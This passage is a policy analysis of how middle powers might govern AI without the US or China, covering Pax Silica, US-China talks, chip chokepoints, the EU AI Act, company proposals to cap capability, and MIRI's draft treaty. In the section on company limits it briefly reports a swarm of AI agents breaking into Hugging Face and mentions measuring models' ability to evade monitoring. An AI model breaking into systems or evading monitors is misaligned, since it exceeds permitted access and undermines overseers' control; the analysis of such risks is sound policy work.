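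These are stated intentions, and the organisation is too new to have a record. Participants in the Brookings discussion pointed out that it had no Western members and few African ones, and some thought it was more about appearances than commitments. They also observed that China has helped other countries build AI mainly by releasing open-weight models. Anyone can download those without joining, so membership adds little unless the promised fund is set up.

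The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Its founding declaration is not binding. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Costa Rica, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth, the same number of governments as had backed the military principles in A Coruña four months earlier.

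Pax Silica has a little money for projects. In July the State Department invited bids for three grants of $1 million to $50 million each. They would pay for a system that certifies and tracks shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals. Panama's ports and customs will try it first. Several participants in the Brookings discussion asked what else the initiative had to offer, since it has published no plan.

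Some governments may have signed Pax Silica partly to keep their access to American models. In June the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants said that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to frontier systems. A government that signs for this reason may not share the American view of AI regulation, and its commitment would depend on the access it receives.

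The United States may not let partners belong to both camps. Reuters reported in August 2026 on a draft American letter telling partner countries to choose between them. A draft can change or go unsent, but this one suggests that some American officials want Pax Silica to be exclusive.

### Direct talks between the two powers

While rejecting global rules, the United States was also negotiating with China. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start new talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

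Xi then visited Washington. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*). The next day, 26 September, the two governments published statements confirming a channel for AI-related incidents. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), they also agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November. The summit produced "no major breakthroughs", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but some analysts thought working-level contacts could keep a problem from escalating.

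On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had been less enthusiastic in September, saying he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

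Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This is the most important reported result but also the least certain, because Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) describes the same meeting without mentioning such an agreement. It reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely on AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

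Bessent's own description was also inconsistent. In one interview, quoted by AsiaOne, he spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The first wording would require a person to take part every time a drone selects a target, while under the second a commander could launch an operation and let the machines choose the targets. Without a published text, nobody outside the two governments can tell which version they accepted, if either.

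Even the narrow version would be notable, because the United States opposed something close to it at the UN. In November 2025, the disarmament committee approved a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, on the same day as the vote on military AI in general. The resolution called on nuclear-armed states to ensure that humans keep ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons. It passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the United States voted against it. Yet Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed on human control over nuclear use in November 2024, and the Trump administration now presents a broader principle as its own success.

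The resolution covered other matters too, so the vote does not show that the United States objected to human control. It more likely objected to the forum. American officials seem willing to discuss limits on AI with China, the one country that could threaten them with it, but not with 191 others. Trump repeated his opposition to "globalist" regulation of AI on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*).

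The talks have not reduced the competition between the two countries. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the competition would not affect the understanding on military AI, and that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The incident channel could still be useful to two rivals that distrust each other, as the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow was, but there is no public record of its use so far.

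### Two rivals instead of one refuser

In the earlier cases, governments that went ahead without a great power rarely had a competing regime to consider. The United States wants members to leave the International Criminal Court but has not offered them another court. The closest example of a competing regime is the clean technology partnership that the United States launched in 2006 with Australia, China, India, Japan and South Korea, after rejecting the Kyoto Protocol. It had no binding targets, and Japan belonged to it while remaining in the protocol.

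The United States and China now each lead their own AI groupings, which could weaken one of the main arguments for going ahead without them. Supporters expect a common standard to become more attractive as more countries adopt it, as the rules for oil tankers did. That works best when the alternative is no standard. If a third of countries adopted one set of tests for AI models, a third adopted American ones and a third Chinese ones, a company would have to satisfy all three or give up some markets, and no standard might have enough adopters to give the rest of the world a reason to follow.

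This has not happened yet, partly because the groupings require so little of their members. Costa Rica helped lead the UN negotiations and the Netherlands started the REAIM summits, and both have since joined Pax Silica. Most governments have not committed to any grouping. The A Coruña principles, the World AI Cooperation Organization and Pax Silica have 88 signatures between them, so even if no country signed more than one, over 100 UN members have signed none.

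Those countries may be better off when both powers compete for their support than when one power refuses to join. A government can ask China for computing and training and the United States for access to its best models, and it can use each offer to improve the other. But this works only while both powers tolerate it, and the draft letter suggests that American tolerance may be limited. Members of the landmine ban could ignore American disapproval more easily because they did not need American mines. A small country that depends on American models would find such a letter harder to ignore.

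The rivalry affects the UN bodies differently because almost every country already belongs to the UN. A great power that withdraws its support therefore leaves its rival with more influence there. CSIS argues that the American rejection of the dialogue has reinforced a leadership vacuum that China appears ready to fill. The US government already complains of Chinese influence in UN bodies, and its absence could increase that influence. The longer the United States stays away, the harder it may be for a later administration to return. Those who favour building rules now for the United States to join later would then have to keep China from dominating those rules in the meantime.

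## What other states can use: supply chains, markets and rules on firms

American and Chinese companies build the best AI models, but neither country can make an advanced AI chip alone, and American developers want customers worldwide. Other governments could use this dependence to influence what developers do, though most of them depend even more on American chips and models.

### How an AI chip is made

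Engineers at Nvidia design the chip in California with specialised American software. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, then builds the circuits on a silicon disc, one layer at a time. For each layer, a machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive chemical, which usually comes from Japan. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and Chatham House notes that ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes machines that use it. Each of these machines contains mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and a light source from ASML's factory in San Diego.

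TSMC then mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of this memory, and Micron, an American company, makes most of the rest.

Analysts call a stage of a supply chain a chokepoint if so few suppliers control it that they can cut others off. The table shows roughly how soon a refusal to supply would affect production.

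| Stage | Main suppliers | When a refusal would take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | United States | At the next new design |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | Netherlands | Over years, because factories keep the machines they have |
| Light-sensitive chemicals | Japan | When stocks run out |
| Making and packaging the processor | Taiwan | Almost immediately |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Within weeks or months, though Micron could supply some |

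Taiwan or South Korea, acting alone, could disrupt the supply of AI chips. Members of the League of Nations could not cut off Italy's oil because the United States had plenty to sell, but any outsider would need several years to replace TSMC's factories in Taiwan. TSMC also makes advanced processors in Arizona, though far fewer.

An embargo would stop new chips from arriving but leave existing ones in use. If the total stock would otherwise keep doubling about every nine months, as Epoch AI's sales figures imply, then nine months after a complete cut-off American companies would have about half the compute they would have had without it, and after eighteen months about a quarter. They could still improve their models through better training methods, so an embargo would slow progress at the frontier but not stop it.

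### Controls that follow American policy

Governments already use these chokepoints, but mostly against China and mostly because the United States wanted them to. The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019. In 2023 it began requiring licences for some older models, and Japan restricted 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020 after a change in American export rules. An American rule in December 2024 stopped the South Korean companies from selling high-bandwidth memory to China.

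The United States can regulate Taiwanese and South Korean sales because its foreign direct product rules cover goods made abroad with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines or software, so a chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese customer can need a licence from Washington. Brookings notes that the rules also cover some chipmaking equipment made outside the United States.

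American policy on what China may buy has been inconsistent, however. In 2025 the government required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and later reversed the decision. The United States may therefore change its policy after allies have restricted their own companies' sales at its request.

Using a chokepoint against the United States would be much harder. ASML and TSMC need American parts, machines and software, and American customers provide about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue. Taiwan also relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion. If Taiwan's government cut off Nvidia, it would risk damaging TSMC, the island's largest company, and losing the support of its main protector.

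Two recent disputes suggest that smaller powers should expect a response when they restrict exports or take control of a firm. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by building up its own suppliers (Liu 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company that makes simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, European carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch government suspended its order within two months.

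Some researchers therefore prefer less confrontational uses of the same position. Chatham House suggests that countries offer their specialised products to frontier companies in return for guaranteed long-term access to models or compute. Brookings wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to make their importance to American industry more visible, but warns that using it as leverage would provoke a confrontation. Either approach might help a country secure its supplies, but would not require developers to change what they build.

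### The American power to cut off models

The United States can withhold finished models as well as chips. Brookings reports that in June 2026 an export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

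The directive therefore hurt American users as much as foreign ones, so the government has a reason not to repeat it in the same form. But if companies start to verify nationality, a second ban would hurt Americans much less. A month before the directive, Anton Leicht predicted in *Threading the Needle*, his blog on AI and geopolitics, that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective".

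Projects meant to reduce this dependence often need American hardware. Noetra, a Japanese effort to build models for robots and factories, has support from 44 companies and organisations, including Sony, Honda and SoftBank. Its planned data centre will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the American government could still delay it by refusing or withdrawing a licence. Brookings recommends that middle powers stockpile chips and keep open-weight models as a fallback, but concedes that these steps would not close the gap in compute.

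A country can also accept that it depends on foreign technology and bargain over the terms. The United Arab Emirates gave up full technological independence in return for American data centres and access to advanced models, and Chatham House thinks it negotiated well because it had money and energy to offer. Such a bargain is risky because American priorities could change, and it gives a government little reason to join a coalition that might annoy its supplier.

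### A plan to deter superintelligence

Alex Amadori and co-authors at Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that warn of extinction risks from AI, propose a far more forceful use of economic power. They want middle powers to form a coalition to prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. They argue that middle powers cannot win a race to build it, and that allying with a superpower would make them depend on its goodwill and its ability to control the technology.

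The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop importing AI services from them. They would agree in advance on red lines for dangerous research and on a penalty for crossing each one, which they would impose together. Penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat another country's AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim the right to defend themselves.

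A state outside the coalition could avoid the penalties by accepting inspections. For the inspections, Amadori and co-authors point to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. That draft has the United States and China lead the coalition, while Amadori and co-authors look for a way to start without either. They expect the disadvantages of staying out to grow as more states join. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate its rival, which would then have to follow.

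The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked in a similar way, so making refusal expensive is a sound approach. But it is unclear whether these members could make the threat severe and credible against the world's two largest economies.

The entry threshold is a poor guide to how much pressure a coalition could apply. At market exchange rates, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada and Australia produce about 30% of the world's GDP, but they have less than 10% of its people, so they would need India or several other large developing countries to meet the population test. The EU and India alone would meet both the GDP and population tests. But that coalition would lack Taiwan and South Korea, whose refusal to sell would have the fastest effect, and withholding Dutch chipmaking machines would take years to have much effect.

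The next difficulty is that members themselves depend on American and Chinese models. If the United States and China were both outside the treaty, its ban on AI services would cut members off from almost all the leading models on the day it took effect. Members would be imposing on themselves the kind of cutoff that the American directive imposed on them in June. They would have to rely on open-weight models that they had already downloaded.

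The United States would also retaliate. Brookings expects it to react even to a much milder project in which middle powers only pool AI resources. It could attach conditions to sales of advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose tariffs on chips and chipmaking equipment, or use its military alliances to discourage members. The draft American letter telling partner countries to choose a side rules out any "duplicative" initiative that conflicts with American expectations. The letter never names China, and its wording could easily cover a coalition of this kind. Financial sanctions like those on the International Criminal Court could also reach members' banks.

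Each member would have a strong reason to let the others bear this pressure. If South Korea stopped selling memory, Micron could charge more for its own, and a member that secretly kept selling could make large profits. Tying every penalty to a red line in advance is meant to solve this by sparing each government from having to decide alone when to act. But the agreement could not force a government to carry out a penalty that its voters or its protector opposed.

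Another problem is that middle powers may become willing to use trade pressure only when it no longer works. Amadori and co-authors accept that it works best early, before the superpowers believe that superintelligence is within reach. Later, a government that expects a decisive advantage over its rivals may accept any temporary loss. But middle powers are unlikely to sacrifice much while superintelligence still seems remote.

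At that point the plan relies on force. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and few governments would accept that training a model counts as one. A threat to attack data centres in a country with nuclear weapons would be hard to believe. If the country did believe it, the threat could lead to the war the coalition wanted to avoid. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft also reserves a right to narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence, once other methods have failed. But the United States and China would be on the same side under that draft, so such an operation would usually target a much weaker state.

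MIRI argues that an agreement can be effective without worldwide adoption if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. A coalition of middle powers would control most of the factories, but American companies design most of the chips and own most of the cloud. MIRI also admits that the methods in its draft for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones, and an American or Chinese government that rejected the treaty would have no need for secrecy.

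Supporters can answer that if superintelligence could kill everyone, even a small chance of preventing that might justify a severe recession, and that cutting the growth of compute for even a year would give researchers and diplomats more time. The argument is reasonable if one accepts its estimate of the danger, but no middle power's government has yet acted as though it accepts that estimate.

### How the EU's rules reach American developers

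The European Union can use its economic weight more gently, by setting conditions for selling in its market. Its AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, those that show "significant generality" and can competently perform many tasks. The Act applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A foreign developer normally has to appoint a representative in the EU, document how the model works and publish a summary of its training data.

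The Act places stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can make it withdraw a model.

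These duties began to apply in August 2025. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and none of the leading Chinese developers was among the first signatories. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Chatham House describes the code as highly contested, non-binding and therefore vulnerable to geopolitical pressure.

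The main delays concern other parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Rules for AI inside products such as medical devices would not apply until August 2028. The original timetable already gave developers of general-purpose models a year without fines, and they have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, but four months is too short to judge whether it will fine an American company.

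There are financial and political reasons to doubt how effective the EU's AI Act will be. According to Chatham House, the EU allocated €1 billion to implementing and enforcing the Act, while frontier developers can spend far more on a single model. Before the Act passed, France and Germany lobbied to weaken its requirements for general-purpose models because they feared for their own companies.

People also disagree about whether the Act changes models or only paperwork. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises both positions. Those who expect only paperwork to change argue that the EU's privacy law spread abroad because companies rebuilt their data systems to comply and had no reason to keep a weaker version elsewhere. An AI company can instead train one model and write extra documents for European customers,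 which costs relatively little. Those who expect models to change argue that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a separate European version would probably cost more than following the code everywhere.

The second argument is convincing for safety tests, because a developer that has tested a model for Europe has tested it for everyone. It is weaker when compliance would make a model less useful or delay its release. A company can then keep the model out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 when it excluded European companies from the licence for some of its models. The Act also has few rules for models that developers keep for their own research, although the most capable systems may spend months in internal use. The EU would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company that publishes its model weights online and has no business in Europe.

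Few other governments have followed the EU. Schwab and colleagues examined rules in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were legally binding, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions covered uses of a system almost four times as often as its capabilities, so officials could usually act only after someone had misused it.

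### Limits that companies set together

Frontier developers could also agree on limits without a treaty. They control the models, which other governments can influence only indirectly, and some of their leaders now want common rules.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the rate at which AI improves (Amodei 2026). He was concerned that AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Under his plan, outside evaluators would first work inside each company with access like an employee's, and Anthropic promised to allow this immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits. Last, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

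On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published the company's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

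OpenAI suggests perplexity as the shared measure. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to each piece that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gave each correct piece a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10, as though it were guessing among ten equally likely options. Companies could promise not to train a model below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

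Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that publishing the company's figures gave competitors a clearer view of its position. He also quotes a comment that perplexity is a better basis for limits than compute, because much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently. Unlike a cap on chips, a cap on perplexity would cover those gains.

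Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but gave three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The table gives the comparison as reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

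| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | General capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan's other objections are that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable a finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

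Those additional measures would cover more of the danger but are harder to compare between companies. All of these measures would also need outside checking, since a company under pressure has reason to report whichever figure looks best. Amodei's resident evaluators could do this. For open-weight models, other governments could do some of the checking themselves, because anyone with the weights of a model that has had only pretraining can calculate its loss on a chosen text.

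Critics doubt that companies should be trusted to set the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing down. A limit that keeps every company in its current position benefits the one that is ahead. But a wish to protect Anthropic's lead would not by itself explain why Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies were behind, responded favourably to the proposal.

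Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to delay better products may be breaking it. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismisses the companies' request for an exemption as "a ruse". European competition law also applies to agreements that affect the European market, so the EU would have some say over a pact between American companies. It could object to the pact, or approve it and require similar safeguards from every developer that sells in Europe.

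An agreement among American companies would leave out their Chinese competitors, whose best open model was about three months behind in early December. If the American companies paused for longer than that while the Chinese companies continued at the same speed, the Americans would lose their lead. But a pause in the United States would probably slow Chinese developers too, because they have partly relied on American models' answers for training.

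### Should middle powers try to influence the frontier?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, a January 2026 essay, Leicht argues that AI safety advocates have tried to use middle powers to change what American and Chinese companies develop, and that this no longer works. He thinks these states should mostly stop trying to influence those companies. He considers the safety part of the EU's code well designed, but expects any developer that finds a rule too burdensome to enlist the US government against it. He sees no way the United States would let another country dictate its AI policy, even under a Democratic president.

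He argues that foreign rules affect American companies most easily when few politicians are paying attention. Officials can then settle the details quietly, and companies adapt before anyone objects. But governments everywhere now regard AI as strategically important, and the US government watches for foreign attempts to regulate its companies. He thinks public campaigns for international limits can even do harm, because they let American opponents describe safety rules as a European import.

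He praises Amadori and co-authors for being honest about what it would take to stop the superpowers, but calls their plan all-or-nothing, with "great rewards for defection". He accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have leverage, but thinks using it would be "economically suicidal". He warns that they might use it anyway if AI damaged their economies badly enough.

Leicht would rather have middle powers prepare for AI that others build. Their governments could invest in defences against AI-assisted crime and terrorism without anyone else's permission. They also need a plan for losing jobs to foreign AI systems. If AI replaces workers in the United States, the US government can tax the companies that profit, but a middle power may lose both the wages and the tax revenue. Leicht and Dean Ball argue in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) that middle powers can compete in adapting frontier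 AI to their governments and economies.

He has also suggested that allied democracies build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years, according to an interview published by Reed. That is $125 billion a year, while Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI. Forethought, a research group, advises against trying because catching up seems very hard. It recommends building factories, robots and chips instead, which become more valuable as AI improves.

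The replies to Leicht question his pessimism about rules more than his advice on the economy. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* takes nearly the opposite position to Leicht's. It argues that it is now up to the middle powers, in cooperation with Silicon Valley, to build international safety frameworks, because both superpowers have chosen to pursue their own interests. This argument explains why someone should do the work, but it doesn't show that the middle powers can make anyone comply.

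Schwab and colleagues tested Leicht's claims against the laws these countries have passed. Their results partly support him, since most provisions are voluntary and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models can act on what they find. But they conclude that governments could close many of these gaps at home, before any international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit. A country could, for example, give its evaluators legal powers or require developers to report serious incidents. Kenya and Nigeria are already drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers in the sample.

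Such duties still depend on the developer wanting to keep selling in the country, and a small market gives it little reason to accept burdensome rules. Several countries with the same duties would have more influence than one. A developer might also agree to report incidents even if it would refuse limits on training, which are where Leicht's objection applies most strongly.

Leicht also wrote before the leading American developers began asking for limits. Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. The US government will have a harder time defending its companies from rules they have requested, although the companies may stop requesting them once a specific rule threatens one of their products. Leicht does not rule out that middle powers could influence development again, if they first become strong enough that the superpowers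 need them.

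## Which AI goals the precedents fit

Many people who want other states to write AI rules without the United States or China point to the landmine ban and similar cases. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some regimes have survived a great power's refusal.
2. Some of those regimes achieved at least part of their purpose.
3. An AI regime would have a purpose of the same kind.
4. The states that refused would have time to adapt before it was too late.

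The first premise is true, and the second is true for some purposes. Members of the landmine ban have cleared mines from much of their own land, but Kyoto's members did little to slow the growth of world emissions. Whether the third is true depends on the AI regime's purpose, which could vary widely.

### Five goals and what each depends on

The table sorts five possible goals by whose behaviour decides the outcome.

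| Goal | What success mostly depends on | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Halting or capping frontier development | The least cautious actor able to continue | The oil embargo the League considered against Italy |
| Common safety testing | Each state's own conduct, and enough adopters to create a standard | Rules for oil tankers |
| Limits on military use | Each state's own conduct, except for nuclear weapons | The landmine ban |
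| Protecting people inside member states | Each state's own conduct | Mine clearance under the landmine ban |
| Shared scientific assessment | The total of what contributors know | The League's health and economic work |

If governments want to prevent anyone from building an AI that people could not control, a single developer that carried on could defeat the effort. This is a weakest-link problem, but only among actors with enough chips and skill to build such an AI. For now, either the United States or China could in effect defeat the effort by staying out, and almost no other state could. An oil embargo against Italy would have had the same weakness, because the United States could have kept supplying oil.

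A cap could also have the more modest aim of reducing effects of AI that grow with the total amount of computing, such as its use of electricity. Even a partial cap would reduce these a little, but countries other than the United States and China have at most 18% of the world's compute, and customers could turn to developers outside the cap. If each state set its own limit, as under the Paris Agreement, the two powers might join, but they could choose limits that their companies would never reach.

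The benefits of common safety tests depend mainly on each state's own conduct. A government that tests a model before its hospitals use it protects their patients whatever other governments do. Shared tests also become more attractive as more countries adopt them, as the tanker rules did. But a tanker has to enter a port, while anyone can download an open-weight model that no member has tested, so testing protects a country much better from unreliable products than from an attacker who uses someone else's model.

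Military limits are harder to classify. If a country requires a soldier to check each target, it may reduce the number of civilians its own forces kill by mistake, even if its enemies have no such rule. The landmine ban is a close precedent and has the same main weakness, which is that a government that expects to fight a country without the rule may decide that keeping it is too risky. Human control over nuclear weapons is different because a mistaken launch by any nuclear power could start a war that harms everyone. An agreement without the United States, Russia or China would leave most of that danger in place.

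Member states can protect people within their borders, for instance from a welfare office's faulty software, without the United States or China. If a foreign company causes the harm, though, the International Criminal Court is a better precedent than mine clearance. A member can claim authority over what happens on its territory, but to enforce a decision it needs something it can act against, such as the company's local staff, assets or sales.

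A shared scientific assessment depends on the total data contributed, but, like the League of Nations' disease statistics, it has no minimum below which it fails. An AI panel would miss more data than the League did because the companies that hold the most important data are in the United States and China, the two countries most likely to refuse a request for it.

### A halt that starts with the United States and China

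The third premise is weakest when the goal is a halt, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) does not rely on it. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Owners would have to keep in a monitored facility any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

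Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so even at full speed they would take two years to reach the limit. A small hidden cluster is therefore almost useless for breaking the rules today. But according to an estimate in the draft, the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. After three years, a run at the limit could produce a model as capable as one that takes 27 times as much computing now. For this reason the draft also bans research that would make training more efficient, although MIRI concedes that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

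MIRI puts the United States and China first because of what would happen if either stayed out. It estimates that if only the United States halted, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, within the three to ten months that recent model comparisons suggest. If both halted but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, MIRI expects another country to reach the same point in a couple of years. It also thinks the two together could persuade or pressure nearly every other state to join.

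The United States and China would form an executive council and could admit other members. The council could amend the treaty without the consent of the other parties, so Japan or Brazil might have to follow changes it had opposed. That is almost the reverse of the Ottawa process, in which small and middle powers wrote the rules.

A state that stayed out could not own or operate AI chips in large numbers, and parties would stop selling it chips and chipmaking equipment. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also suggests banning imports of AI services from non-parties. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computers for approved work, and poorer ones would get help with the cost of monitoring. Parties could also act against any state that worked towards superintelligence, using force as a last resort.

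The draft makes one exception, for Taiwan, whose disputed status complicates membership. MIRI suggests that Taiwan could accept the rules and inspections without joining, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The team treats outsiders so harshly because they could weaken a halt without ever building superintelligence themselves. Researchers could move to non-member countries, and companies could send work there that members had banned. Developers there, with no safety costs, could undercut members' companies, which would then lobby against the treaty. These are all forms of leakage, and a great power outside the treaty would have the money, chips and jobs to cause a lot of it.

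The Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which MIRI partly models its draft, is a mixed precedent. Many experts credit it with keeping the number of nuclear powers low. Both superpowers of the time supported it, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and have nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and then tested one. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, as MIRI believes, an AI treaty with four such exceptions would fail.

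MIRI does not expect governments to accept all this at once. The path it describes starts with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, then adds secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles one of those early steps, but neither has publicly proposed a joint limit on training.

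### How members would get out

Most proposals for a halt include little about how it would end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power used in training, while some countries with much less capability stay outside. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed sets conditions for ending once it has succeeded. They mostly cover what happens when a member wants to leave early.

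Finke recommends a five-year cap. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or end it. The idea comes from the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which committed governments to research before they had agreed on any limits. Finke would apply the limits first, because AI changes much faster.

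A badly chosen condition could give one country a legal veto over ending the treaty. For example, the members might agree to lift the cap once a single global AI project exists. If the treaty required a particular state to take part in that project, that state could keep the cap in force by staying out.

Members could also withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened their interests, a shorter period than most treaties require. Finke chose this period by imagining an outsider that had acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and was starting to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members could be free of the cap by the time the outsider was ready. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause. MIRI's draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing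 state must give up or disable its large clusters, because MIRI worries more about what that state would do after leaving.

Finke's reasoning is difficult to apply to a cap that the United States rejects. American companies would already be ahead when the cap took effect, so members would have grounds to leave on the first day. But they could not count on general treaty law to release them. The Vienna Convention allows a state to cite a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it, and they would have foreseen the American lead.

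### Copying the Ottawa process

The case for going ahead is stronger for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) urges governments to leave the consensus forum where they have discussed these weapons since 2014. They could negotiate independently, as Canada did on landmines, or through the UN General Assembly. The paper bases this advice on the treaties that ban landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons.

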